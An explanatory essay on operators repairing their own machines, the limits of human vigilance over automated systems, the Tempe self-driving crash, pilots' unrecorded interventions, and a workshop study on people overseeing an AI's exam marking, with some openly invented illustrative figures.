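When operators fix faults themselves instead of waiting for someone else, each stop gets shorter, but the machine stops about as often as before unless they also prevent faults. The following figures are invented and describe a machine that a factory needs for 40 hours a week.

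| | Stops a week | Average downtime per stop | Total downtime | Average run between stops | Chance of an hour without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist control | 12 | 30 min | 6 h | 170 min | 70% |
| Operators respond faster | 12 | 15 min | 3 h | 185 min | 72% |
| Operators prevent half the faults | 6 | 30 min | 3 h | 370 min | 85% |
| Operators do both | 6 | 15 min | 1.5 h | 385 min | 86% |

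Faster response and prevention save the same three hours, but prevention also lets the operator leave the machine for longer because it more than doubles the average run. With faster response alone, someone still has to stay almost as close to the machine as before.

In 1991 two of the researchers reanalysed the assembly-machine data to separate fault prevention from quicker repair. The machines stopped less often, which was clear evidence that the operators were preventing faults as well as fixing them in the engineer's place. The researchers concluded that specialists should become trainers and advisers to the operators.

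If a factory counts stops by calls to maintenance, the count will fall as soon as operators stop calling, even if the machine breaks down as often as ever. The average downtime per stop can also mislead. Suppose ten of a machine's 12 weekly stops last six minutes each and the other two last 150 minutes each. If operators prevent eight of the short stops, the average rises from 30 minutes to 78, and a manager may think repairs have become slower.

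### The robot line

The next study began by accident, when a company introduced a new payment system on a robotics line and the operators responded by taking more responsibility for managing faults. *Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992) compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 shifts after it.

The line's running time improved progressively. At first, stops became shorter because operators responded to faults faster. Later, operators also began to prevent faults, which increased running time further.

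This differs from the assembly machines, where prevention explained the result. Training may account for the difference. The assembly operators learned maintenance and fault correction as part of the redesign, so they could have started preventing faults early. The change on the robot line began with pay, and its operators may have had to clear the same jam many times before they started to see what led to it.

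A two-week trial might show the quicker response but miss the prevention, which comes later and is what reduces the need for someone to watch the system. At one shift a day, 127 shifts take about six months, and at three shifts a day they take eight or nine working weeks.

### How far the evidence goes

All 228 shifts come from one robot line. Successive shifts share the line's faults, materials and many of its people, so they provide much less evidence than 228 independent observations would. They can show that this line improved, but not how often other lines would improve.

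The line did not get operator control at random, so other changes may have contributed to the gains. The new payment system could have made people work harder at everything, not only at dealing with faults. New equipment also tends to become more reliable as engineers correct its early problems, which would reduce stops much as prevention by operators would. Growing reliability is a weaker explanation for the early gains, because it would not obviously shorten the wait for repair just after a change in pay.

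High-variance machines improved more, as one would expect if operators' knowledge matters most where faults are varied. But those machines may also have started with more downtime, which would have left more to reduce.

Job redesign also changes several things at once. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, a theoretical paper from the same year, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) identified four features of an operator's job that new technology can alter: control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production, and social interaction. An operator who learns to repair a machine probably gains more of the first three at once. The assembly-machine study therefore supports giving operators training and authority together, but it can't show that authority alone would have worked.

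The equipment is also more than 30 years old. Newer machines can diagnose some of their own faults, which might let operators do more of the repairs, but they may also have sealed units and locked software that operators can't open or change. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A factory can get better evidence from its own machines. If it has ten similar machines, it could pick five at random, train their operators and let them make repairs, then do the same with the other five after a few months. A new product or a bad batch of material would affect both groups, so comparing them would give a better estimate of the change's effect than comparing this year with last year. Ten machines is still a small sample, but the test costs little more than changing them all at once.

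### Evidence from whole companies

*Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance*, a broader study of 80 manufacturers, reports a similar result. Companies that gave shop-floor workers richer jobs and more skills performed better afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance. The gain in profit came through higher productivity. Just-in-time stock control and total quality management had little relationship with later performance, and advanced machinery had only a minor effect.

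Eighty companies provide far better evidence than one robot line, and the measure of earlier performance rules out the simplest objection, that successful firms can afford to offer better jobs. However, richer jobs include much more than repairing one's own machine, and a company with improving management might introduce them along with other useful changes.

"Empowerment", the usual name for such policies, is also a loose term. In their chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Wall, Wood and Leach use it for several different practices, from self-managing teams to workers' seats on management boards. In a survey they cite of 564 British manufacturers, 72% had adopted some form of empowerment but only 23% used it extensively. A company could truthfully report that it had adopted empowerment even if its operators still had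 to wait for an engineer to clear a jam.

### When operator control gains little

*Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes a British case in which giving operators of complex technology more responsibility for faults did not raise performance as expected. The researchers traced this to a lack of feedback, so they arranged for operators to receive specific, timely information about the faults they could correct themselves.

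The operators then called engineers less often, and the number of calls kept falling. Machine utilisation rose. The operators reported no change in motivation, but they shared more knowledge and were less likely to make expensive mistakes. This suggests they had already been willing to deal with faults but had lacked the information to do it well.

Other research also gives some support to knowledge over motivation. Wall, Wood and Leach review a study of 337 service employees that measured four parts of feeling empowered: finding the work meaningful, feeling competent, having a choice in how to do it, and having an impact. When the researchers took all four together, only competence went with higher performance ratings from supervisors. (The measurements were all taken at one time, so good performance may have made people feel competent, and not the other way round.)

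Giving operators more control should also help less where there is little to learn. Drawing on research in five fields, including organisational theory and human factors, Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002) argue in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty* that the effect of empowerment on performance depends on how uncertain the work is. If a machine has one common fault with one known remedy, a written instruction covers nearly everything an experienced operator could discover. An engineer should probably remove the fault or automate the remedy before anyone redesigns the job around it.

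By the same argument, operator control is most useful where faults are hardest to understand, which can make operators uncomfortable. *Perceived Uncertainty in Self-Managed Service Teams* (de Jong, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2001) studied teams that repaired office equipment in the Netherlands, and defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation provides. Team members who felt more uncertainty were less satisfied with their jobs. How much they felt depended more on the organisation around the team than on relations within it. A company that gives operators difficult faults to fix therefore also needs to give them manuals, fault histories and access to specialists.

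Operators can't fix every fault. Wiping a belt in the yoghurt plant took only a sponge and some knowledge, but an operator can't redesign a bad tray or safely open a high-voltage cabinet after a short course. Permission to repair a machine also doesn't help with a failure the operator never notices.

Finally, the specialist may already arrive quickly. If the ten machines are clean and stop only every 30 minutes, they wait an average of 1.9 minutes for someone to arrive. If the specialist then takes two minutes to clear the stop, an operator would have to clear it in under four minutes to be faster. Any large gain would have to come from preventing faults, and the factory would need to judge whether the operators could prevent enough of them to justify the cost of their training.

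### Twelve people checking an AI's marking

People who oversee AI systems can end up in jobs much like the operator's under specialist control, especially if they used to do the work the system now does. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this change with 12 people who had marked exams. They held two workshops with computer scientists and two with psychologists. Each workshop had three participants and consisted of two sessions of two hours.

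The participants received 82 answers that OpenAI's o4-mini model had marked, along with a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the marking, or about 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and the goal impossible to achieve. One psychologist knew that the task was oversight but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because of how the answers were laid out. Participants said they felt unsupported, bored, tired or useless.

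Participants then looked for ways to check only some of the answers. Several groups would focus on unusual answers and on those with full marks or none, where they expected more errors. One participant looked for students who might fail because the AI had marked them too harshly, and had a better experience than others in the same group. Another looked for marks the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about taking them away.

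In the other session, the groups drew the interface they wanted. Faas and colleagues interpreted the results with the SMART model of work design, in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 points for designers to consider, and the table gives examples from each of the five areas.

| Characteristic | Problem in the marking task | What participants proposed |
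|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Rechecking easy answers was dull | A separate area for borderline and unusual answers |
| Mastery | People weren't sure whether to mark or oversee, or where the AI was weak | Confidence scores, explanations and the AI's marking policy |
| Autonomous | People could choose a method but didn't know what they had authority to decide | Sorting and filtering, so that overseers choose what to check |
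| Relational | The work offered no contact with students or other overseers | Comments for students, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers |
| Tolerable | Checking everything was too much | Progress bars and reminders to take a break or finish |

Some groups also limited their own power to intervene. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants had noticed that they were tempted to take over the marking when they had a button for changing a mark.

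Correcting a mark is a different kind of repair from fixing a machine, so this may not be the preference for specialist control that it looks like. When an operator repairs a feeder, the machine can go back to packing cartons. An overseer who changes one mark does a piece of the AI's work and leaves the cause of the error in place, so the AI may repeat the mistake in the next 40 answers. Overseers would have the equivalent of operator control if they had authority over the marking scheme. One group came close to this by proposing that overseers give the AI further instructions and have it mark the tests again. If overseers could also see how the marks changed, they would get the kind of feedback that the operators in the British case had lacked.

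Faas and colleagues link their findings to four conditions for effective oversight taken from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system, control over their own attention and conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Leaving control to specialists limits an overseer's power to act, and poor feedback limits their knowledge, so even a diligent, well-qualified overseer can be unable to do much.

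The workshops help show why an oversight job feels unworkable, but they are weak evidence for the remedies. All the participants were aged 20 to 32, none regularly oversaw an AI system, and they did the task for only 20 minutes. They produced opinions and paper sketches, and the workshops didn't test whether the proposed interfaces would help people catch more errors. Some proposals could make oversight worse. For example, participants wanted to discuss marks with a humanlike AI colleague, which the researchers warn could lead people to rely on it too much.

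*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows people for three months as they oversee AI in their everyday jobs, and examines all five SMART characteristics. Most earlier research consisted of short laboratory studies and focused on how AI erodes mastery and autonomy, with little on whether people found oversight stimulating or even tolerable. Three months is long enough for overseers to get bored and to learn which of the system's errors they can prevent.

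## Whether a person watching would notice a failure

Operators who know how to repair a machine still have to notice that something is wrong with it, which is hard when it fails silently. Many systems have a person watching solely to notice failures, and much research suggests that people do this less well than their employers assume.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. In her account, designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove as much human work as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks may have little in common, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

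Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. When an experienced operator changes the output of a chemical process, they make a few small adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

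Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was running. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought that operators could not be relied on even to watch the system and call an expert when necessary, because people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

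If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The argument's claim that people lose the ability to take over needs different evidence from its claim that they fail to notice when they should. A watcher who has lost the skill to run the process by hand may still be useful if pressing a stop button is enough.

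### Mackworth's clock

The half-hour limit comes from research that began in the Second World War. Trained British radar observers, flying over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines, were missing more of the echoes the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank white dial in equal steps, one a second. They had to report when it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

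Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly until the end, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on military crews. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. The people who took a break recovered fully.

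A fall of 10% is a real loss, but it doesn't support Bainbridge's claim that effective watching becomes impossible. A factory would still prefer that watcher to none. Mackworth's figures could be too high or too low for a particular machine, though. The pointer's double jump came 36 times an hour, while a silent failure may come once a month, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. But the jump was also over in an instant, whereas a label that drifts off centre stays there until someone moves it back, so a watcher has longer to notice it.

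Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told some to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but this made no difference. Others waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement* and conclude that interruptions and feedback on performance helped Mackworth's watchers, while urging them to be attentive did not. If so, the call may have helped mainly by interrupting the task. For a supervisor who wants better watching, scheduling breaks is probably a better first step than posting reminders to stay alert.

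### Missing a fault and hesitating to report it

A watcher who reports fewer faults has not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, separates the ability to tell a signal from normal running (sensitivity) from the willingness to report a doubtful one (the criterion). Sensitivity has a standard measure,

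d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of normal events wrongly reported),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The invented figures below show a watcher at the start of a shift and three ways in which the detection rate could fall from 80% to 60%.

| What has changed | Signals reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
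| The watcher is more reluctant to report | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| The watcher is worse at telling faults from normal running | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| The watcher looks away a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 |

The detection rate is the same in the last three rows, but the remedies differ. A reluctant watcher, like the worker who hesitates to pull the andon cord, may need a supervisor who doesn't mind false alarms. Someone who can't see the difference needs a clearer display, and someone who looks away probably needs a break or a different job. This is why *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises researchers for relying on detection rates alone.

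Researchers have disagreed for 60 years about which of these causes the vigilance decrement. In 1963, one pair of experimenters attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that looking away is easy to mistake for a mixture of the two, as it would be in the table. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one recent study found all three, but later studies using the same method found robust effects only for a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. This is fairly good news for employers, who can change the consequences of a false alarm or the length of a watch more easily than a person's sensitivity.

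### Watching a system that is usually right

People may also check a system less because it has worked well, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

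For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. In another condition, where people only monitored the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

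The participants became complacent when they had other work, which is awkward for anyone designing a factory job. Toyota's handbook treats standing beside a running machine as waste, and the natural remedy is to give the person something else to do. If the person is there to catch silent failures, the extra duties may make the job look more productive but defeat its purpose.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected to find complacency but did not. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. The students had to spot conflicts, meaning any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced conflicts but missed two, one early in the session and one near the end. Each conflict stayed on the screen for up to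 90 seconds.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early conflict detected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time to detect it | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Late conflict detected | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to detect it | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

The aid made people slower to notice its first failure, perhaps because they had not yet learned that it could fail. By the end, the two groups were about equally slow and missed about the same number of conflicts. Both groups' boredom ratings had also risen, from about 3 to 6 on a nine-point scale. The late misses therefore look more like a vigilance decrement than complacency.

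With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The late detection rates of 75% and 80% are compatible with the aid lowering detection by 30 percentage points or raising it by 20. The result also fits that of Parasuraman and colleagues better than it first appears, because the students had no separate job to attend to and had to keep scanning the screen for a different kind of fault that the aid didn't cover.

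A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation usually improved performance while everything worked, but people tended to do worse when it failed and they had to take over by hand. The losses were largest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. This finding supports Bainbridge's point about lost practice, but the meta-analysis doesn't measure how often people notice a silent failure.

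One remedy is to give people back some of the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that a related approach, passing tasks between the person and the automation as conditions change, improved monitoring. This is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a packing line, where a person might apply labels at a tenth of the machine's speed.

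### How much protection a watcher adds

Thackray and Touchstone's results allow an estimate of how much a watcher adds. Their aid missed two of the 12 real conflicts in a session. At that rate, it would miss about 167 of 1,000 conflicts. People with the aid detected 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, or 87.5%, so a watcher would leave 12.5% of the 167, or about 21, undetected.

| Who is checking | Conflicts missed per 1,000 |
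|---|---|
| Aid alone | 167 |
| Person alone | 100 |
| Aid with a person watching | 21 |
| Aid with a person late in a two-hour watch | 42 |

Even a bored student cut the number of missed conflicts to an eighth on average, and to a quarter late in the watch. But the researchers chose in advance which conflicts the aid would miss, so those were no harder than others for a person to see. In real systems, the same fog or dirty lens may cause both the software and the person to miss a conflict, in which case the person adds much less protection.

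The protection also depends on how quickly people react. Students took an average of 6.6 seconds to find and acknowledge a pair that the aid had announced, and 26 to 28 seconds for one it had missed. If the controllers had only 15 seconds to act, most of the detections behind the 87.5% figure might have come too late.

A watcher who can overrule a system may also make it worse. Suppose a decision aid is right 99% of the time and its user catches half its errors, but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions the aid makes 100 errors and the user corrects 50. The user also spoils 198 of the 9,900 correct ones, so the two together make 248 errors. The user improves the results only if

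share of errors caught × number of errors > share of correct decisions spoiled × number of correct decisions.

If an aid is right 99% of the time and its user catches half of its errors, the user must wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.5% of its correct decisions, or supervision will add more errors than it removes. If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.05%. A more accurate aid therefore needs a more precise user, even if the user never becomes complacent. Users can avoid many of these false corrections by asking for a second opinion before overruling the aid, and the limit is less strict if missed errors do far more harm than false corrections.

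Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for overseeing AI, that oversight can introduce errors as well as remove them. They argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them, and whether the available intervention works. If a person watching would notice 80% of failures but could prevent harm in only half of those cases, supervision would prevent harm in 40% of failures.

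### Skilled watchers in complex systems

Most of the evidence that people monitor poorly comes from simple displays and inexperienced people. Operators in real control rooms have more to do and understand, and several studies suggest that this helps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between six and 36 sources of signals for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, though they still missed a fair number of signals. Moray and Haudegond (1998) also found no decline over time in a complex, changing task.

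Complexity doesn't always help, though. In another experiment in the chapter, people watching three displays performed worse and worse from the first signal onward. The difference may be whether the added complexity gives people something interesting to think about or just more places to look, but according to the chapter, the question is unsettled.

Mumaw and colleagues (2000) observed operators at nuclear power plants and found that they monitored actively and skilfully. For example, an operator who knows that a pump is under repair can guess which readings will be odd that day and check those, instead of waiting for a pointer to jump. An observational study can show that operators have such skills, but it can't show how many silent failures they miss, because the observers may not know about those failures either.

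Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in reasonably complex systems. They think that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and prefer to build knowledge from studies of complex work. This is a good reason not to apply a 10% decrement to a nuclear control room. The objection is weaker where the watcher's job is simple and dull, such as looking at cartons or sitting behind the wheel of a car that drives itself along the same road every night.

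### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was that the driver failed to watch the road, having been visually distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

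The investigators also found serious faults in how Uber had designed the driver's job. The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had made the software wait a second before responding to an emergency, and the driver heard a warning only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber also disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did.

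The Board therefore listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Nobody braked that night because the driver was looking at a phone, but it was because of the company's design that one person's inattention had gone undetected beforehand and was enough to cause a death.

If Uber had only replaced the driver, the next one would have had the same dull task, alone and without a useful warning. Research on drivers gives some reason to expect that the next driver would have had the same problem. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who do other things while automation is on are less aware of the traffic than people driving manually. It is less clear whether automation itself makes drivers look away. In *Effect of Partially Automated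 Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing a marked increase in glances off the road.

If a conscientious driver watches the road 95% of the time, about one in 20 sudden failures will still happen while the driver is looking away. A fleet with 100 such failures a year will have about five that nobody sees in time. Disciplining drivers can raise the 95% a little, but a second check that works during the other 5% would probably help more.

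### Inserting faults to test the watcher

An employer can find out whether a watcher would notice a failure by causing some harmless ones. This takes five steps:

1. List the silent failures that the person is there to catch, and set a deadline for noticing each.
2. Insert examples at random times, including late in the shift and while the person is busy with other duties.
3. Record whether the person notices, and how long it takes from the start of the fault to a useful response.
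4. Count false alarms over the same period.
5. Put the same faults through an automatic check.

Someone has to be ready to remove the bad product or take control during the test, and the test is unsuitable if a missed fault could hurt anyone. A simulator or a recording is safer for vehicles and chemical plants. It is fair to tell people that tests will happen, though not when, and to promise that nobody will be punished for the results.

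Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. It is therefore better to test watchers by putting a crooked label on a carton than by making the labelling machine malfunction, and to tell them about each test soon afterwards, so they know the machine didn't cause the fault.

Frequent tests also make watchers look better than they are, because people detect more signals when signals are common. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people trained with frequent signals still do better when signals become rarer. Regular tests may therefore improve the watching as well as measure it, but the factory can't assume that the results will last if it later stops the tests. Recording each person's response to their first inserted fault separately helps. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, everyone caught the aid's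 first failure, but people with the aid took twice as long as people without it.

If a watcher detects 15 faults in 20 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Estimating a rate near 75% to within ten percentage points takes about 72 tests, or 24 days at one test per shift and three shifts a day. The factory would need 29 detections in a row to show with 95% confidence that a watcher catches at least 90% of a type of fault.

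Invented results for the carton-packing machine might look like this:

| Inserted fault | Deadline | Person in time | Camera in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 3 mm off centre | 1 min | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wrong label, correctly placed | 1 min | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Recorded grinding noise at the feeder | 10 min | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The camera should take over checking for the first fault, and a barcode reader could probably take over the second. The person is the only check on the third, and catches it well. Averaged across the three faults, the detection rate would be 73% for the person and 33% for the camera, and a manager might conclude from this that the person is the better check for everything.

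The result also depends on the deadline for catching a fault. At 60 cartons a minute, someone who notices a crooked label after five minutes has let 300 bad cartons through. The share of faults caught before the deadline is a more useful measure than the average response time, because a few very quick responses can offset several late ones in the average.

### What a poor result means for the machine

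If the watcher catches only six of 20 inserted faults, the factory shouldn't rely on the watcher to stop that kind of fault. It should also expect its log to be missing some failures. If the log lists three silent failures in the past year, all found by a watcher who catches about 30% of them, the likeliest total is about ten, with seven unnoticed. With only three cases the estimate is very rough, and the true total could be anywhere from three to nearly 30, but a manager who reads the log as "three failures a year" is probably too optimistic.

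The test alone doesn't show that the machine is unreliable, because the factory chose how many faults to insert. A machine that rarely fails can be safer than one that often fails, even if its watcher is worse. If a machine fails silently once in ten years and its watcher catches 30% of failures, the watcher misses an average of 0.07 failures a year. A watcher who catches 90% of failures still misses about five a year if the machine fails every week.

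A poor result does not show that the watcher is careless. If several people miss the same fault, it may be invisible from where they stand, or they may be busy clearing jams. The factory can repeat the test with a rested person who has no other duties. If that person does much better, the problem is the design of the job, and if not, the fault may be too hard to see.

Removing a watcher who catches only 30% of failures would still increase the number of bad cartons, unless an automatic check has done better on the same faults. The person may also notice faults that were not on the list. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so neither the watcher nor the camera can be tested on one. The best available substitute is to have someone who doesn't work on the line invent a few faults and keep them secret from both the watchers and the engineers who set up the camera.

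## When people should keep watching a reliable system

Engineers cannot build an automatic check for a fault that nobody has thought of, but a person watching the machine may still notice it. This is a good reason to keep someone beside a machine that rarely needs help, and it counts against the strong form of the Toyota view, in which all supervision is a defect. People may also prevent accidents without anyone recording it, and some failures would do so much damage that a second check seems worthwhile however rare they are.

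### Faults that nobody has listed

In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that operators have to handle situations that designers did not consider. Such situations are more common in complex systems, which often change before anyone has fully described them.

The report cites a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, where published procedures set a route, altitudes and speeds for the descent. Only 12.4% of the flights kept fully to the route and altitudes, even with a tolerance of a mile to either side and 300 feet up or down. An automatic check that flagged every such deviation would have raised an alarm on about seven flights in eight. The reasons for the deviations are unclear, though avoiding storms may be one. Engineers could set wider limits, but the check would then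 miss some real problems.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that engineers only need to define what is normal, which is much shorter than listing everything that could go wrong. A camera that checks the position of a label will catch a crooked one whether the cause is a worn guide, a bad roll of labels or something nobody has seen before. Checks on the result therefore cover many unlisted causes, but they don't cover unlisted kinds of harm, such as a new glue that taints the food inside the carton. The camera would pass every carton, though someone at the machine might smell the glue.

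### What pilots do on ordinary flights

Accident records contain the failures that people caused or could not prevent. If a crew deals with a problem and lands safely, there is usually nothing to investigate. Holbrook and colleagues point out that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and that people use this figure to argue for removing pilots. The figure does not count the accidents that pilots prevented.

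According to an official working group that the NASA report cites, crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. The American pilots' union used the same percentage for a striking calculation in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. The union concluded that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. It doesn't show its working, but the 80% figure gives the same answer:

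629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 157,250.

This number counts malfunctions that crews handled, most of which would probably not have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. It is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the crew, then crews prevent more accidents than human error contributes to. If the share were one in 1,000, crews would prevent about 157 accidents for each one involving human error.

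That is good evidence against removing the crew from today's airliners, but weaker evidence against an aircraft designed to fly without a crew, because its systems would handle some of the malfunctions themselves. The 20% figure also supports the other side, because engineers should trace the faults in a machine that needs a person to deal with a malfunction on one run in five.

### How NASA looked for prevented accidents

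Holbrook and colleagues wanted to know what pilots and controllers do when nothing goes badly wrong. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe something unexpected that had happened in routine work. One crew had hit a bird and reported it on a shared radio frequency so that controllers and the crews behind them would know. Reporting it added to the crew's work and did not help their own flight.

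The researchers also questioned 12 air traffic controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. Ten said they adapted to changes or disturbances at least once in every session at their position. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no procedure specified, and seven of them did so daily. These numbers may be somewhat high because the researchers had first given the controllers a presentation on the value of adapting.

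Little of this work appears in the official records. The controllers regarded it as their job, and the reporting system gave them few ways to describe it. It had only four categories for what the controller did about an anomaly, compared with 14 for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem.

To find prevented problems in flight recordings, the researchers took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down and 500 that were not. They trained a program to estimate, from earlier in the descent, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. Then they searched the normal flights for any where the estimate rose and then fell. On one flight, the estimate dropped sharply after the selected speed was lowered. On another, it fell after the pilot slowed a steep descent.

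These two flights show what prevention can look like, but not how often it happens. A high estimate on a flight that ended normally could be a false alarm from the program. To tell prevention from a false alarm, the researchers would need to find out what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing, perhaps by replaying the descents in a simulator.

As well as watching, pilots plan, talk to controllers and change the aircraft's speed and course, so when something goes wrong they know what the aircraft has been doing. The NASA evidence supports keeping skilled people who actively help run a system. It gives less support to seating someone at a screen to wait for a failure, which people do rather badly in detection experiments.

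### Whether the surprises run out

Defenders of the strong claim can accept that people handle surprises and still expect that fewer people will be needed over time. Each surprise that people handle can become a new automatic check if someone writes it down. Some of what experienced people do is also regular enough to copy. For example, pilots must test the aircraft's control surfaces before take-off but can choose when. Holbrook and colleagues examined 980 departures from Barcelona and found that two-thirds of these tests took place at one of five turns on the way to the runway.

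Adding a check after each surprise helps more when the same surprises would otherwise repeat. Suppose a system can go wrong in 100 unlisted ways, each of which happens on average once in ten years. People will see about ten surprises a year at first. If engineers add a reliable check after each new one, the rate will fall to about 3.7 a year after ten years and 0.5 after 30. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 unlisted ways, each of which happens on average once in 1,000 years. People will again see about ten surprises a year at first, but if engineers add checks in the same way, the rate will still be about 9.7 a year after 30 years.

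The intervention log can help tell these cases apart. A standard method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type as the share of past events whose type has occurred only once. If a log has 200 interventions and 30 of them have causes that appear only once, about 15% of the next ones will probably have new causes. If this share falls every year, the factory can expect to need its watchers less. If it stays level, new checks are not keeping up with new problems, and the factory should keep someone who can deal with them. The estimate assumes that the system stays the same, so a new product or a software update makes it less reliable.

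Even when unexpected problems keep occurring, a person doesn't always have to watch the system. If it stops safely whenever its results look wrong, someone on call can deal with a cause nobody foresaw.

### Paying for a check on a rare catastrophe

When a failure would be catastrophic, a person may be worth employing even if they almost never have anything to do. A watcher is worth the cost if

failures per year × share the watcher would prevent × loss per failure > yearly cost of watching.

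Suppose a plant fails silently once in 1,000 years on average, and each failure costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year. Paying people $50 an hour to watch the plant around the clock costs $438,000 a year. If they prevented half of the failures, they would save an average of $500,000 a year, so the watching would be barely worth its cost.

The plant should first consider an automatic check, though. If one costs $50,000 a year and prevents 80% of the failures, the remaining expected loss is $200,000. A watcher who still prevents half of the remaining failures then saves only $100,000, because there are fewer failures left to prevent.

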